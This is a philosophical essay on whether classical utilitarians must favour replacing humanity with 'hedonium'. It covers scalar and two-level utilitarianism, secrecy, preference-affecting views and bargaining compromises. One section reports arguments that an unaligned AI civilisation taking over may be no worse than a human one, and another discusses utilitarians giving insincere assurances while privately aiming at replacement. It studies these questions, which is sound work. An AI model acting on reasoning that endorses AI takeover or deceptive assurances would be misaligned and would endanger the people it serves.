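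The threshold looks worse if the numbers change slightly. Suppose Smith is choosing between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. A utilitarian with time to persuade only one of them should talk to Jones, because a dollar more is at stake. Yet under a threshold of $10,000, Smith's choice is between right and wrong, while Jones acts wrongly either way.

Norcross concludes that utilitarians should only rank acts from better to worse. On this scalar view, there is more moral reason to do a better act, but no further fact about which act morality demands.

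A scalar utilitarian who gives up duty as a basic category has to give up permission as well, so the absence of a duty to do more does not make it permissible to choose the preserve. Norcross would not tell the doctor who stays at home that he has broken a requirement, nor that he is "completely unstained morally", and he would say neither to the programmer who spares the Milky Way. On the scalar view, 100 still ranks above 99, so there is more moral reason to bring about the all-hedonium future.

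The size of the gap between the two outcomes also matters. Norcross imagines two amoral gods, each about to create a world by flipping a coin. Bart's world will score either +1 or −1, and Lisa's will score either +1 or +1 billion. You have time to talk to only one of them. You should obviously talk to Lisa, even though only Bart might make a world that is bad overall. Haggstrom's choice between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ happier ones is much more like Lisa's. A scalar utilitarian wouldn't call the programmer's decision to spare the galaxy wrong, but would have to accept that few decisions anyone could make would give up more value.

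The scalar view does leave room for choosing less than the maximum. Norcross compares moral reasons with reasons of health. Judging that cauliflower is better for me than pizza gives me a reason to eat it, but doesn't settle what I will have for dinner. He thinks a moral theory can't determine how much weight a person gives to moral reasons as against prudential or aesthetic ones. So a scalar utilitarian can choose the preserve out of love for humanity and admit that the moral reasons favoured the alternative. This is close to Bostrom's position, and I see nothing inconsistent in it, but the reason for the choice is then love rather than utilitarianism.

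Not everyone accepts that utilitarians must abandon thresholds. *Is Norcross right about right* finds Norcross's arguments against maximising and satisficing accounts of rightness unpersuasive, and Chappell, in *Deontic pluralism* (2019), keeps both a maximising "ought" for what we have most reason to do and a satisficing one. On Chappell's view, someone who chose the preserve might meet their obligations while having most reason to choose something else.

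### Rules, motives and the archangel

Another approach keeps the maximising standard but denies that people should use it to make decisions. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick defines utilitarianism as a theory about which conduct is objectively right, and adds that its standard need not be what people consciously aim at. If experience shows that people produce more happiness by acting from love, loyalty or honesty, utilitarians should want them to act from those motives.

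In the twentieth century R. M. Hare developed this into a two-level theory. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules such as "keep your promises" without calculating. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose the rules and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge, unlimited speed of thought and no human weaknesses. The archangel would need no rules, because it could work out the best act every time.

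A rule like "never replace a population that wants to live" is an excellent one for human beings, because they are prone to error and self-deception. The case for it weakens as the agent becomes more like the archangel. Someone able to rearrange galaxies might have very good information about the results, but they might instead have only ordinary human judgement, in which case they would need the rule more than anyone.

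Peter Railton gives a subtler account of motives in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality* (1984). He describes a tennis player obsessed with winning who finds that he plays better when absorbed in the game for its own sake. The player still wants to win, and would drop the new approach if it stopped working, but he isn't pretending to love tennis. *The Alienation Objection* uses the term "sophisticated consequentialist" for someone who approaches morality this way. Such a person is committed to a life that actually produces good results, but isn't especially concerned to think like a consequentialist.

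Railton's moral example is Juan, who looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that people who try to save it alone tend to burn out. He doesn't look after Linda in order to improve the world, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible.

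A utilitarian could love the human world as Juan loves Linda, and defend it for its own sake, but only as long as that attachment does more good than the alternatives. Juan's marriage meets this condition because close relationships really do make human life go better. Preserving the human world would no longer meet it once the utilitarian learned that the same galaxy could safely hold vastly more pleasure.

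Railton goes further and allows that the happiest life open to someone might require them to stop believing in hedonism altogether, even though hedonism could still be the correct standard for judging that life. A utilitarian who gave up utilitarianism in this way might protect the preserve very reliably, but would no longer be accepting it as a utilitarian.

In his discussion of celibacy in *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick calls a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. He adds that this rests on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. Hedonium would remove that support, because other animals would no longer be the next best alternative to a human population.

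### Williams on integrity

Bernard Williams thought utilitarianism was mistaken about something more basic than how to deliberate. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, a soldier called Pedro is about to shoot twenty captives but will let the rest go if Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them. In another case, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them or leave it to a rival who would pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Utilitarianism implies that Jim should shoot and George should take the job.

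Williams objects to how the theory reaches these answers. Utilitarians have the general project of producing the best outcomes, but they also have particular projects, such as raising a family, making music or fighting cruelty. The theory counts these only as one set of satisfactions among everybody's, so what Jim must do depends on what Pedro happens to want. Williams thinks it absurd to expect people to drop the commitments their lives are built around whenever doing so would produce a better outcome overall. This is his objection from integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and their deepest convictions.

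The all-hedonium future would require all of humanity to set aside its projects. George at least does so for other people, whereas humanity would do so for minds that do not exist yet and might have no projects at all.

Williams points out that the project of maximising satisfaction would be empty if nobody had any other projects to satisfy, and that people generally find happiness by caring about something besides happiness. If so, a utilitarian has good reason to protect what people care about, but only where humans are the ones producing the happiness. Williams also notes that a good outcome may include pleasant experiences that satisfy nobody's project, and hedonium could consist entirely of those.

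A utilitarian might instead spare humanity because the prospect of replacement horrifies people. Williams raises a problem for this argument by imagining a society in which most people are so prejudiced that the presence of a small, harmless minority distresses them. If all distress counts, removing the minority might maximise happiness. A utilitarian can avoid this by ignoring distress that is irrational by utilitarian standards, but would then have to ignore horror at a happier universe on the same grounds. Classical utilitarians have usually counted distress whatever its cause, so they would count this horror, but the distress of a few billion people is very small compared with the happiness of 10³⁶ minds.

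Railton answers the integrity objection by defending the willingness to question one's commitments. People often form their deepest projects when young, under the influence of their family, class or culture. Someone who refuses to examine these projects loses some control over their own life. Railton doesn't think people must question everything at once or stay permanently detached from what they do.

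This answer works well for Juan, who can examine his marriage and keep it. It is less help to someone who concludes, after the same kind of examination, that they should make way for hedonium. Railton would probably not reach that conclusion, because he rejects hedonism and recognises several basic goods, including knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty. A classical utilitarian can accept his account of motives but, as a hedonist, cannot accept his list of basic goods.

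A related complaint is that utilitarians treat people as containers for pleasure, so that one person's death doesn't matter if someone else gains the pleasure lost. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply with the example of an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others. She values each painting separately and regrets the one she destroys. Utilitarians can likewise value each person for their own sake, and see each death as a loss that gains elsewhere do not cancel. Such utilitarians would still replace humanity, though they would regret doing so.

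### A morality hidden from most people

If a utilitarian should sometimes hide the theory from themselves, they may also have reason to hide it from others. Sidgwick accepted this and argued that it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, because the open act would set a harmful example. Similarly, a bridge that one traveller can cross safely might break under an army. He added that this doctrine should stay fairly secret, and that utilitarians might reasonably want most people to reject some of their conclusions.

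He even thought it could be best for one person to do something and everyone else to condemn it. His example is rebellion, which is sometimes justified but would happen too often if society did not condemn and punish rebels. By the same logic, it might be best for almost everyone to regard replacing humanity as monstrous while a few utilitarians quietly worked towards it.

Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suggests an elite that manages a population by principles it does not share with them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They accept that secrecy can affect what is right, and argue that this helps explain why we should accept consequentialism even while disapproving of some of its implications. Disapproval of secret wrongdoing may be a useful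 attitude, in which case feeling it toward a particular act is not strong evidence that the act is wrong.

That may keep the theory consistent, but it makes a utilitarian's assurances harder to trust. As *Publicity in morality* points out, standard act-consequentialism also judges acts of teaching and espousing morality by their consequences. Saying "I accept the preserve" is one such act, so a utilitarian should say it if saying it does the most good, whether or not they intend to leave the preserve alone.

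Sidgwick would have urged caution here. He thought that a conscientious person could rarely be sure that a secret exception would do no harm, and that concealment tends to damage one's own habit of honesty. These warnings are sensible for someone who has to live among other people for decades, but they matter less to someone planning a single act that would leave nobody to find out.

### Living with people who disagree

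Carl Shulman argues that ranking outcomes is only part of what morality is for. Human moral practice also includes rules for getting along with people who rank outcomes differently, such as the rules that let rival ideologies share a liberal society, or that let families who each put their own children first treat one another fairly. Most forms of utilitarianism leave these rules out.

The omission does little harm while utilitarians are a small minority with limited power. Shulman thinks that if they had unlimited power, most forms of the theory would call for something ruinous to nearly everyone alive. Classical utilitarians would turn the resources humans need to survive into hedonium. Some negative utilitarians would want to remove every living thing that might suffer.

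A risk-neutral maximiser would accept a series of bets that almost certainly destroys the universe. Suppose that each bet has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the universe and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each bet raises expected value by 2%, so the maximiser takes it every time it is offered. The universe has about a 1 in 840 chance of surviving ten bets and practically no chance of surviving a hundred.

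Most people therefore have reason to oppose giving absolute power to any kind of utilitarianism, even if they agree with utilitarians about most everyday questions. Utilitarians can foresee this opposition, so Shulman concludes that many of them have reason to let their theory "self-efface", or give way to a less threatening one that would achieve more of what they value. A movement can find allies by sincerely respecting other people's lives and institutions, rather than making enemies by planning to dismantle them.

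Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley apply similar reasoning to government spending on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, can argue that almost any sacrifice today is worthwhile if it slightly reduces the risk of human extinction. Democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument, because citizens would not accept the sacrifices. But Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts benefits to people alive now, justifies spending far more than governments do. They recommend that longtermists advocate this level of spending in politics, because it would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as the extreme sacrifices would.

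The compromise requires little sacrifice because the two sides want much the same thing. Preventing a pandemic is good for present citizens and for anyone who might live in a million years. But the two sides disagree about how to use distant galaxies. If existing human preferences determined how all of them were used, a classical utilitarian would lose 99% of the possible value, on the invented scores above. The argument applies much better to the preserve, which gives existing people a great deal and loses the utilitarian only a tiny share of the possible value.

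### If nobody could object

Suppose a utilitarian has complete and permanent control, so that nobody can resist, retaliate or refuse to cooperate. Most of the reasons for adopting a gentler theory then disappear, because the utilitarian has no need to win allies or fear enemies. Williams discusses the "precedent effect", in which one person's justified act encourages others to do something similar when it is not justified. That effect would disappear too, because nobody else could copy the act.

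Sidgwick wrote that the paradoxes about secrecy would vanish in an ideal community of enlightened utilitarians, since everyone would act on the same principles. Such a community would also have no need to compromise over hedonium, because its members would agree that it should replace them, even if they regretted it.

A utilitarian would still have practical reasons to keep humans around for a while. The utilitarian might be wrong about whether hedonium feels anything, and people who disagree can help find mistakes. It would be reckless to destroy the only beings known to be conscious based on an untested theory. But a utilitarian with unlimited time could test the theory, and this reason for caution would weaken as the results came in.

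Whether the rules for living together still apply when there is no opposition depends on why they matter. If they matter because they produce good results, there is no reason to follow them when breaking them would produce better ones. Many people believe instead that the rules matter in themselves, because it is wrong to impose one's own ranking of outcomes on people who reject it. On that view, which fits well with Shulman's claim that morality contains more than a ranking of outcomes, the rules apply with or without opposition. But someone who holds that view has given up the consequentialist part of classical utilitarianism.

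### The best option available

Nobody has nearly that much control, so a utilitarian may not need to relax the maximising standard. Sidgwick's definition concerns the conduct that will produce the most happiness "under any given circumstances". Norcross describes the standard maximising view as comparing an act with the alternatives available to the agent. If other people would block the all-hedonium future, bringing it about is not one of those alternatives.

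A utilitarian who agrees to the preserve in those circumstances is still maximising, because they have chosen the most valuable outcome they could get. The strict standard makes the compromise obligatory, and it would be wrong to hold out for everything and end up with nothing. A classical utilitarian should also support a human-governed future if the only alternative were extinction, so long as that future contained more pleasure than suffering.

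A small chance of the all-hedonium future can be worth more in expectation than a safe human-governed future, so a utilitarian can't treat the all-hedonium future as unavailable just because it is unlikely. The compromise is the best available option only if every attempt to reach the all-hedonium future is worse in expectation, counting the damage a failed attempt would do.

The compromise also has to be the best one available to the utilitarian. If people would be content with a thousand stars, a maximiser has no reason to offer them the whole Milky Way, unless the larger offer makes agreement more likely or more stable. Utilitarian theory doesn't require maximisers to regard the terms as fair or final. They can keep to the agreement while trying to persuade the people inside the preserve that some of their unused stars would be better as hedonium.

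## Whether counting preferences instead of pleasure removes the conflict

A utilitarian who wants to keep existing human preferences could count them. Under preference utilitarianism, people's attachment to their families, their cultures and the survival of their species would count directly, whether or not it brought them pleasure. Tomasik finds this view plausible because it extends the Golden Rule. He would like other people to satisfy his preferences, which isn't always the same as making him happier, so he should satisfy theirs.

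But a total that covers all possible beings also includes preferences that nobody has yet. Suppose a community has 1,000 units of resources and ten preferences, each of which has a strength of 10 and requires 100 units to satisfy. Satisfying all ten gives a total of 100. Suppose also that one unit is enough to create a new mind and satisfy its only preference, which has a strength of 1. The same resources could then support 1,000 such minds, for a total of 1,000. Even if each frustrated human preference counts as −10, replacing the humans' projects with the new minds gives a total of 900.

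The strength of human preferences does little to remove the conflict. Tomasik imagines a universe inhabited only by Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy, who cares twice as strongly about preventing them. If preferences count by strength, Dorothy should get her way. But three Chrises would outweigh one Dorothy, and a designer could also make each Chris care more.

John Rawls complained in 1982 that theories of this kind treat people as "bare persons", ready to drop any attachment when a new one promises more satisfaction. *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) discusses two cases that support the complaint. In Derek Parfit's case, someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy at once. Neither the drug nor the desire feels good or bad. In Christoph Fehige's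 case, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. Both schemes produce satisfied desires, but it is hard to see how they benefit anyone.

By contrast, introducing a friend to a hobby they come to love seems to benefit them, although they had no desire for it beforehand. A hedonist can easily explain the difference, since the hobby brings pleasure and the red tree doesn't, but a preference utilitarian needs another explanation.

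### Valuing the satisfaction or the thing wanted

The simple version of the theory may be wrong about what is valuable. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) distinguish two versions of preference utilitarianism in *Value Based on Preferences*. On the satisfaction version, which Österberg defends, the satisfaction of a preference is valuable. On the object version, which Rabinowicz defends, whatever the preference is for is valuable. If Ronnie wants to dance tonight, the combination of his wanting to dance and his dancing is valuable on the satisfaction version. On the object version, his dancing is valuable, and his desire only explains why.

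Van Weelden (2018) points out in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* that the satisfaction and object versions can agree completely about how well Ronnie's life is going. They disagree when somebody could change what Ronnie wants. Rabinowicz and Österberg connect the satisfaction version with a benevolent spectator, who wishes people well without sharing their aims. Such a spectator might be just as pleased if people wanted something cheaper. They connect the object version with a participant, who takes on other people's aims as their own. A participant who takes on somebody's love of rainforests wants there to be rainforests, so giving that person a pill to make them love car parks would achieve nothing.

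The object version therefore seems to protect what people care about. Rabinowicz accepts that if we now prefer the rainforests to survive even in a world where nobody cares about them, their survival in that world would be valuable. But this version bases value on the preferences people actually have, and if those include preferences that somebody goes on to create, either choice will look right once it is made. If the community in the example serves its humans, only their ten preferences are actual, and serving them scores 100 against −100 for the alternative. If it makes the new minds, their thousand preferences become actual too, so serving the new minds scores 900 and serving the humans would have scored −900. The theory therefore can't help the community decide. Restricting it to preferences that exist before the choice would solve this, but would lead to the difficulties in the next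 part.

McNaughton and Garrard (1996) argue that the object version isn't utilitarian at all, because utilitarians care about how well sentient beings fare, and on the object version even a world without any such beings could be valuable. Van Roojen (1996) shares this doubt but suggests repairing the view by saying that the things a person wants may themselves make up her good, so that someone who cared about her welfare would want those things for her. On the repaired version, however, people with different desires would have different goods, and a designer could again look for people whose good took few resources to achieve.

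Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, suspects that the object version can't supply what utilitarianism needs, because a utilitarian has to add values together and the valuable things are no longer all of one kind. Amounts of satisfaction might be summed, but it is less clear how to add the value of a forest to the value of a dance.

### Counting only existing preferences

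In 1989 Brian Barry suggested a more direct solution, which is to favour satisfying desires but be neutral about creating satisfied desires. He modelled this on the population slogan that we should make people happy but needn't make happy people. Such views are now called preference-affecting views. In the example, serving the humans scores 100 and replacing their projects scores −100, because creating and satisfying the thousand new preferences adds nothing to the score.

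Michael St. Jules defends such views in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* (2024), adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson. Arneson is happily married to Sam and devoted to his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments and leave him wanting only to read about science, which he would do obsessively and with great pleasure. He doesn't want to take the pill, even though his life would go better by every general measure of subjective well-being, including the satisfaction of his desires.

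If well-being is all that matters, the pill is good for Arneson and, side effects aside, we should force him to take it. St. Jules thinks it would be worse for him, because he will have the attitudes that favour the pill only if he takes it. So he neglects no future self by refusing it. A smoker who ignores the illness he will have at sixty makes an ordinary mistake about his own good, because he neglects a future self who will exist anyway.

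A utilitarian could instead add a rule against manipulating people. St. Jules replies that a rule about one's own conduct gives no reason to stop someone else from slipping Arneson the pill, and that it is odd to forbid giving him the pill because it wrongs him while insisting that it is better for him. A hybrid theory could count new satisfactions but require them to outweigh the loss of old ones by some margin. This might protect Arneson, but it would do little to protect humanity, since the gains from replacing people could be large enough to exceed almost any margin.

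A pure preference-affecting view is surprisingly hard to state. Dietz gives the example of a woman whom someone hypnotises into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, getting it surely benefits her. The theory has to count her new desire after the hypnosis without treating it as a reason for the hypnosis. Dietz goes through several attempts and finds serious costs in each:

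- Fehige's "antifrustrationism" treats a frustrated desire as bad and a satisfied one as merely neutral, like a debt repaid. Creating the desire and then satisfying it achieves nothing, as intended. But a perfectly satisfied life is then no better than never having been born, and one unmet desire makes it worse.
- A theory could ignore future desires. It would then see no benefit in saving money for someone who will need it later but doesn't yet care.
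- A theory could ignore a desire only from the standpoint of whoever is deciding whether to create it. How well someone's life goes would then depend on who was asking, and when.

The hypnosis case also shows that a preference-affecting view may not protect humans once the thousand new minds exist. The view removes a reason to build them, but if somebody else has already built them, the minds' preferences are as real as anyone's, and serving them scores far more than serving the humans. The view may then favour giving the new minds nearly everything, so people who wanted to rely on it would have to stop anyone from building them.

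This protection also weakens over time. Within about a century, almost everyone alive now will be dead, and their wish for humanity to continue will be a past preference. Rønnow-Rasmussen asks how much such preferences should count and finds no satisfactory answer. In one example, Tom doesn't mind whether he sells the family home. His sister used to be strongly opposed but is now mildly in favour, and it seems wrong to frustrate her present wish for the sake of the stronger one she used to have. Yet if past preferences never count, deathbed wishes are worth nothing in themselves. Each new generation's preferences will deserve protection in turn, but if people gradually stopped having children, the only frustrated wishes might eventually belong to the dead.

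### The price when there are three options

Preference-affecting views also inherit a problem from the views about population on which Barry modelled them. *Repugnance and replacement* describes three possible futures for a million people:

- In A, the million live very good lives, at a welfare level of 100.
- In A+, the same million live at 101, and 99 million extra people have lives barely worth living, at a level of 1.
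- In Z, all 100 million live at a level of 3.

Comparing A, A+ and Z in pairs leads in a circle. A+ seems better than A, because the original million gain and nobody loses. Z seems better than A+, because the same people exist and their welfare is higher in total and more equal. But A seems better than Z to anyone who is neutral about creating happy people, because the original million lose 97 each and the extra people, who would otherwise never exist, don't make up for that loss.

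Someone who trades on such preferences can lose money and gain nothing. In an example from *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, a trader is neutral about whether an extra happy person exists, so they accept a cent to let that person exist. The trader then pays a dollar to make the person happier, and accepts another cent for the person not to exist. The extra person doesn't exist, just as at the start, and the trader has lost 98 cents.

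Considering all three options together can break the circle, but the result depends on how they are compared. If we count only the people who will exist whatever happens, A+ wins. The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a fairer procedure, which first rules out any future that is worse than another with the same number of people, then picks whichever remaining future is best for those who will exist anyway. The first step rules out A+ because it is worse than Z, which has the same number of people, and A then beats Z. But if Z has one more person, the numbers are unequal, so the first step rules out nothing and A+ wins.

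The same essay applies this to replacement by comparing three futures. In the first, eight billion present humans and a trillion future ones live very well, with a welfare of 1,000 each. In the second, they live at 2,000 each, served by ten trillion artificial minds whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. In the third, the eight billion die early, no more humans are born, and eleven trillion artificial minds live at 10,000 each. On many views, including quite a few that claim to put existing people first, the third future is best. Counting only present people leads to the second, where a vast class of servants could have had far better lives. A version of Dasgupta's procedure leads to the first, even though the second would double every human's welfare.

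Preference-affecting views also have difficulty with future people whose identity depends on our choice. On a "narrow" view, we have no reason to create someone with a wonderful life rather than someone else with a much worse one. A "wide" view avoids this by comparing the two as if they were the same person, but it then implies that replacing a trillion future humans with a trillion happier artificial minds would be an enormous benefit. Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that every view of this kind faces one problem or the other. This doesn't prove that existing preferences have no special weight, but it does mean that a utilitarian can't treat preference-affecting views as a fix without drawbacks, since adding up everyone's welfare never produces circular rankings.

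### Human preferences against those of AI systems

If satisfied preferences matter whoever has them, human preferences might have no special claim, even if no others took fewer resources to satisfy. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues this in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). If attempts to make AI systems share human preferences (technical alignment) fail, AI systems with other preferences might take over and build their own civilisation, whereas an asteroid strike would leave nobody. Barnett thinks that a total utilitarian, whether hedonist or preference-based, has no clear reason to regard the AI civilisation as worse than a human one.

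Much of the case depends on human preferences being very different from utilitarian ones. Most people want wild places left as they are, even if data centres full of happy minds could replace them. Few would support drastic measures to raise the birth rate. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families, so any other conscious minds would arise largely as a by-product of the economy, much as they might under AI rule. AI systems trained on human writing would also learn human moral concepts, and could be more utilitarian than people are.

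Barnett still thinks human extinction would be terrible, mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and supports alignment work for their sake. But the total view doesn't give existing people priority.

Critics first replied that AI systems might not be conscious. Barnett answers that consciousness probably evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm, and that leading theories explain it by kinds of information processing that machines could share. Rohin, an alignment researcher who debated Barnett in the comments, is less confident. He suggests that pleasure and pain may have evolved because an animal has to think and learn with the same brain. Current AI systems may not need anything similar, because a separate training process adjusts the network. He puts the chance that something like this is right at about 20%, though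 he calls the number made up. For a hedonist this is a substantial risk, because a civilisation that felt nothing would be worth nothing. But this uncertainty reduces the expected value of AI rule only in proportion to the chance that AIs feel nothing, and Barnett points out that conscious AI minds might produce much more value per unit of matter.

A second reply is that humans are more likely to aim at the good. Rohin offers a toy model with a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold a thousand, including utilitarianism. An AI that shared human values would give utilitarianism a weight of one in a thousand, while an AI with randomly drawn values would give it an average weight of one in a million. Ryan, who also works on AI safety, adds that a committed minority might be enough. If 90% of people compete for status by buying land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the 10% who want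 to do good could cheaply buy most of the universe's computing power. Minds designed to have good lives could also contain far more value than minds that exist to do a job.

Barnett responds that the toy model makes utilitarianism look like a rare accident. If it were so fragile, future humans would probably lose it too, since it barely existed 500 years ago. If it is an idea that many intelligent beings would reach, AI systems could reach it as well. Rohin grants that human values drift but expects future humans to have much more in common with him than an AI would. I find Rohin's reply stronger than Barnett allows. Some humans are utilitarians, which is better evidence about what humans might do than any we have yet about the AI systems in question. But it only suggests that future humans are more likely than AI systems to be utilitarian, and neither side has a good way to measure how much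 more likely. Barnett puts the chance that alignment work is harmful by total utilitarian standards at over 30%, and Rohin agrees that harm is plausible.

The third reply, from a commenter called Caleb, is that human control keeps options open. If it turns out that AI minds should inherit the universe, humans can hand it over later. Barnett objects that waiting isn't neutral, because everyone now alive would meanwhile age and die, and a new generation with its own values would replace them. That would be a real loss for people now alive, but it doesn't answer the point about reversibility, since humans could still give up control later, while an AI that had seized it might never give it back.

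The option could be worth a great deal. On the earlier illustrative assumption that human life is a thousandth as efficient as hedonium, a future that sticks to existing preferences achieves 0.1% of the maximum. If there is a 10% chance that humans later decide to fill the universe with hedonium, the expected value rises to about 10%. As Ryan notes, though, an option is only worth having if someone will use it well. Nearly all of this value comes from the chance that human preferences will change, so a classical utilitarian who accepts these replies has reason to leave humans in charge but also to hope that their preferences change.

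### Raising the baseline

David Pearce's programme would let people keep most of their preferences while changing how life feels. Arneson's pill replaces what he loves, whereas a higher hedonic set-point (the level of mood to which a person tends to return) would leave him in love with Sam and still mountain biking, but far happier. Pearce thinks that even a radical rise in the set-point would intuitively preserve most of a person's values, memories and existing preferences. He suggests that the prospect attracts some people, while hedonium appeals to almost no one, partly because people expect to survive the first but not the second.

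He isn't sure that the self would survive, or that its survival matters. Few people complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or regret losing their sense of identity during it. A hedonist may ask why bliss without a self should be welcome for a minute but not for ever. One answer is that people come back from ecstasy to lives they care about, and might feel differently about it if they didn't. But that answer relies on preferences, which a hedonist can't give independent weight.

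For the same reason, a hedonist can welcome Pearce's proposal only as a first step, unless nothing better is ever possible. If it made people ten times as efficient at producing pleasure, a universe full of them would, on the figures above, produce 1% of the maximum instead of 0.1%. The hedonist would value the added happiness, but not the fact that people kept their preferences. Keeping them could even be a drawback, because one of those preferences is not to be replaced.

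### The hedonist's case against preferences

A hedonist may reasonably ask why preferences should count at all. Wanting and liking appear to depend on different systems in the brain, so people can crave things they don't enjoy. Tomasik mentions that people with electrodes in the reward areas of their brains may want stimulation without getting any pleasure from it. In a more extreme hypothetical case, a pig's one overriding desire is to be brutally tortured, and the desire only grows during the torture, although the pig is in agony throughout. Satisfying that preference seems monstrous. Tomasik imagines that an artificial mind could end up like the pig if its emotional centre sent the right signal but the sign flipped on the way to the centre that controls action.

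Preferences can also be satisfied or frustrated without affecting anyone's experience. If the last rhinos die today, that frustrates the preferences of people who wanted the species to survive, even if they never hear of it. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a choice between two worlds. In one, living beings enjoy the experiences they want. The other has no living inhabitants, but contains everything that its dead inhabitants wanted to exist after them. If the dead wanted it strongly enough, an unrestricted preference utilitarian should choose the uninhabited world. Hedonists can fairly object that nothing in that world matters to anyone.

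It is also unclear which things have preferences. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 22.5 degrees, and Tomasik is willing to give it a tiny amount of weight, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for half a minute. The natural way to exclude thermostats altogether is to require consciousness, but a hedonist will then say that feeling was what mattered all along.

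Hedonists have an answer even to the Golden Rule. A person's decision resembles an election among the parts of their brain, and the parts that lose have feelings too. Suppose most of your neurons would accept a kick in the knee for a day at an amusement park, but you refuse. Tomasik feels some sympathy for the neurons that would have accepted. He still opposes kicking you against your will, partly because outsiders may judge your interests worse than you do and partly because the power to overrule you invites abuse.

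Preference utilitarians can deal with some of these cases by appealing to what people would want on reflection. Many addicts wish they had no craving, and someone who craves without enjoyment may well wish the same. Tomasik ultimately leans towards such a theory. The hedonist's cases are persuasive where a want is unfelt, confused or unwelcome to the person who has it. Arneson's preference for his marriage is none of these, since he understands the pill and knows how much he would enjoy his new life. People who fully understood hedonium might likewise refuse it, and the case of the tortured pig gives no reason to think them mistaken.

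### Which part of the theory has to go

Classical utilitarianism makes people replaceable in two ways. Its hedonism permits replacing a person's attachments with more pleasant ones, and its total view permits replacing the person with someone else. A theory that gives up only one of these views still permits the replacement that follows from the other. The table shows what each combination of views implies when the gain is large and there are no side effects. For the alternatives to hedonism and the total view, it uses the versions that count only existing preferences and only existing people, respectively.

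| What counts | Replace people with more efficient minds? | Force the pill on Arneson? |
|---|---|---|
| All pleasure (classical utilitarianism) | Yes | Yes |
| All satisfied preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasure of existing people only | No | Yes |
| Existing preferences only | No | No |

Only the last view protects existing preferences in principle, and it stops doing so once minds with competing preferences exist. Its holders may still call themselves utilitarians in a broad sense, since they weigh existing preferences impartially and judge acts by how well those preferences are satisfied. But they are not classical utilitarians, because they reject both hedonism and the total view, and they see no loss in a galaxy that stays empty.

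That last difference makes a compromise possible. Someone who counts only existing preferences has no reason of their own to fill distant galaxies with hedonium, but they also have no objection as long as nobody alive minds very much. A classical utilitarian strongly wants to fill those galaxies and would lose very little by leaving one galaxy for people.

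## Bargaining models of compromise between value systems

Two groups that want different things from the same resources can fight for control or agree on a division. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, compares what each group would get from an agreement with what it could expect without one. Its models take each group's values as given, so a classical utilitarian can go on valuing only pleasure and still use the models to work out when a compromise is the best available option.

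### A settlement worth more than a fight

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, whose owner could decide the future of everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering, even if most wild habitats have to go. Each movement has a 50% chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to the winner and defeat is worth 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each movement.

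The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that bigger animals don't depend on. They could keep some of every species and fill some of the gaps with lifelike robots. If the ecologists thought the result was about 60% as good as winning, both sides would get 60 for certain.

These numbers are invented, but the reason for the gain is general. The ecologists care about some parts of nature much more than others, so the welfarists can get most of what they want from the parts that matter least to the ecologists. If the two movements had exactly opposite preferences, their scores would always add up to 100, and neither could get more than 50 without pushing the other below 50.

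### The acceptance rule

If the best use of all attainable resources has value *V*, then for someone with a linear view, a guaranteed share *s* of that value is worth *sV* and a probability *p* of getting all of it is worth *pV*, so they should accept the share when *s* is greater than *p*. As Tomasik puts it, they can treat a 10% chance of controlling the universe as control of a universe one-tenth the size.

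Suppose that in a fight, utilitarians have a 10% chance of winning all resources, and preservationists, who want human life to go on much as it does now, have a 90% chance. The preservationists' value rises linearly until they have 1% of resources, which satisfies them completely. On a scale where each side's best outcome scores 1, fighting is worth 0.1 to the utilitarians and 0.9 to the preservationists. If they instead agree to give the utilitarians 99% of resources and the preservationists 1%, the scores are 0.99 and 1. Both sides are better off, and under the acceptance rule the utilitarians should accept because 0.99 is far more than 0.1.

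Many other divisions would also be better than fighting. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among them, now called the Nash bargaining solution. The solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains, each measured against having no agreement. If an agreement leaves one side no better off, the product is zero, however much the other side gains.

| Utilitarians' share of resources | Utilitarians' score | Preservationists' score | Product of gains |
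|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.080 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1 | 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.089 |
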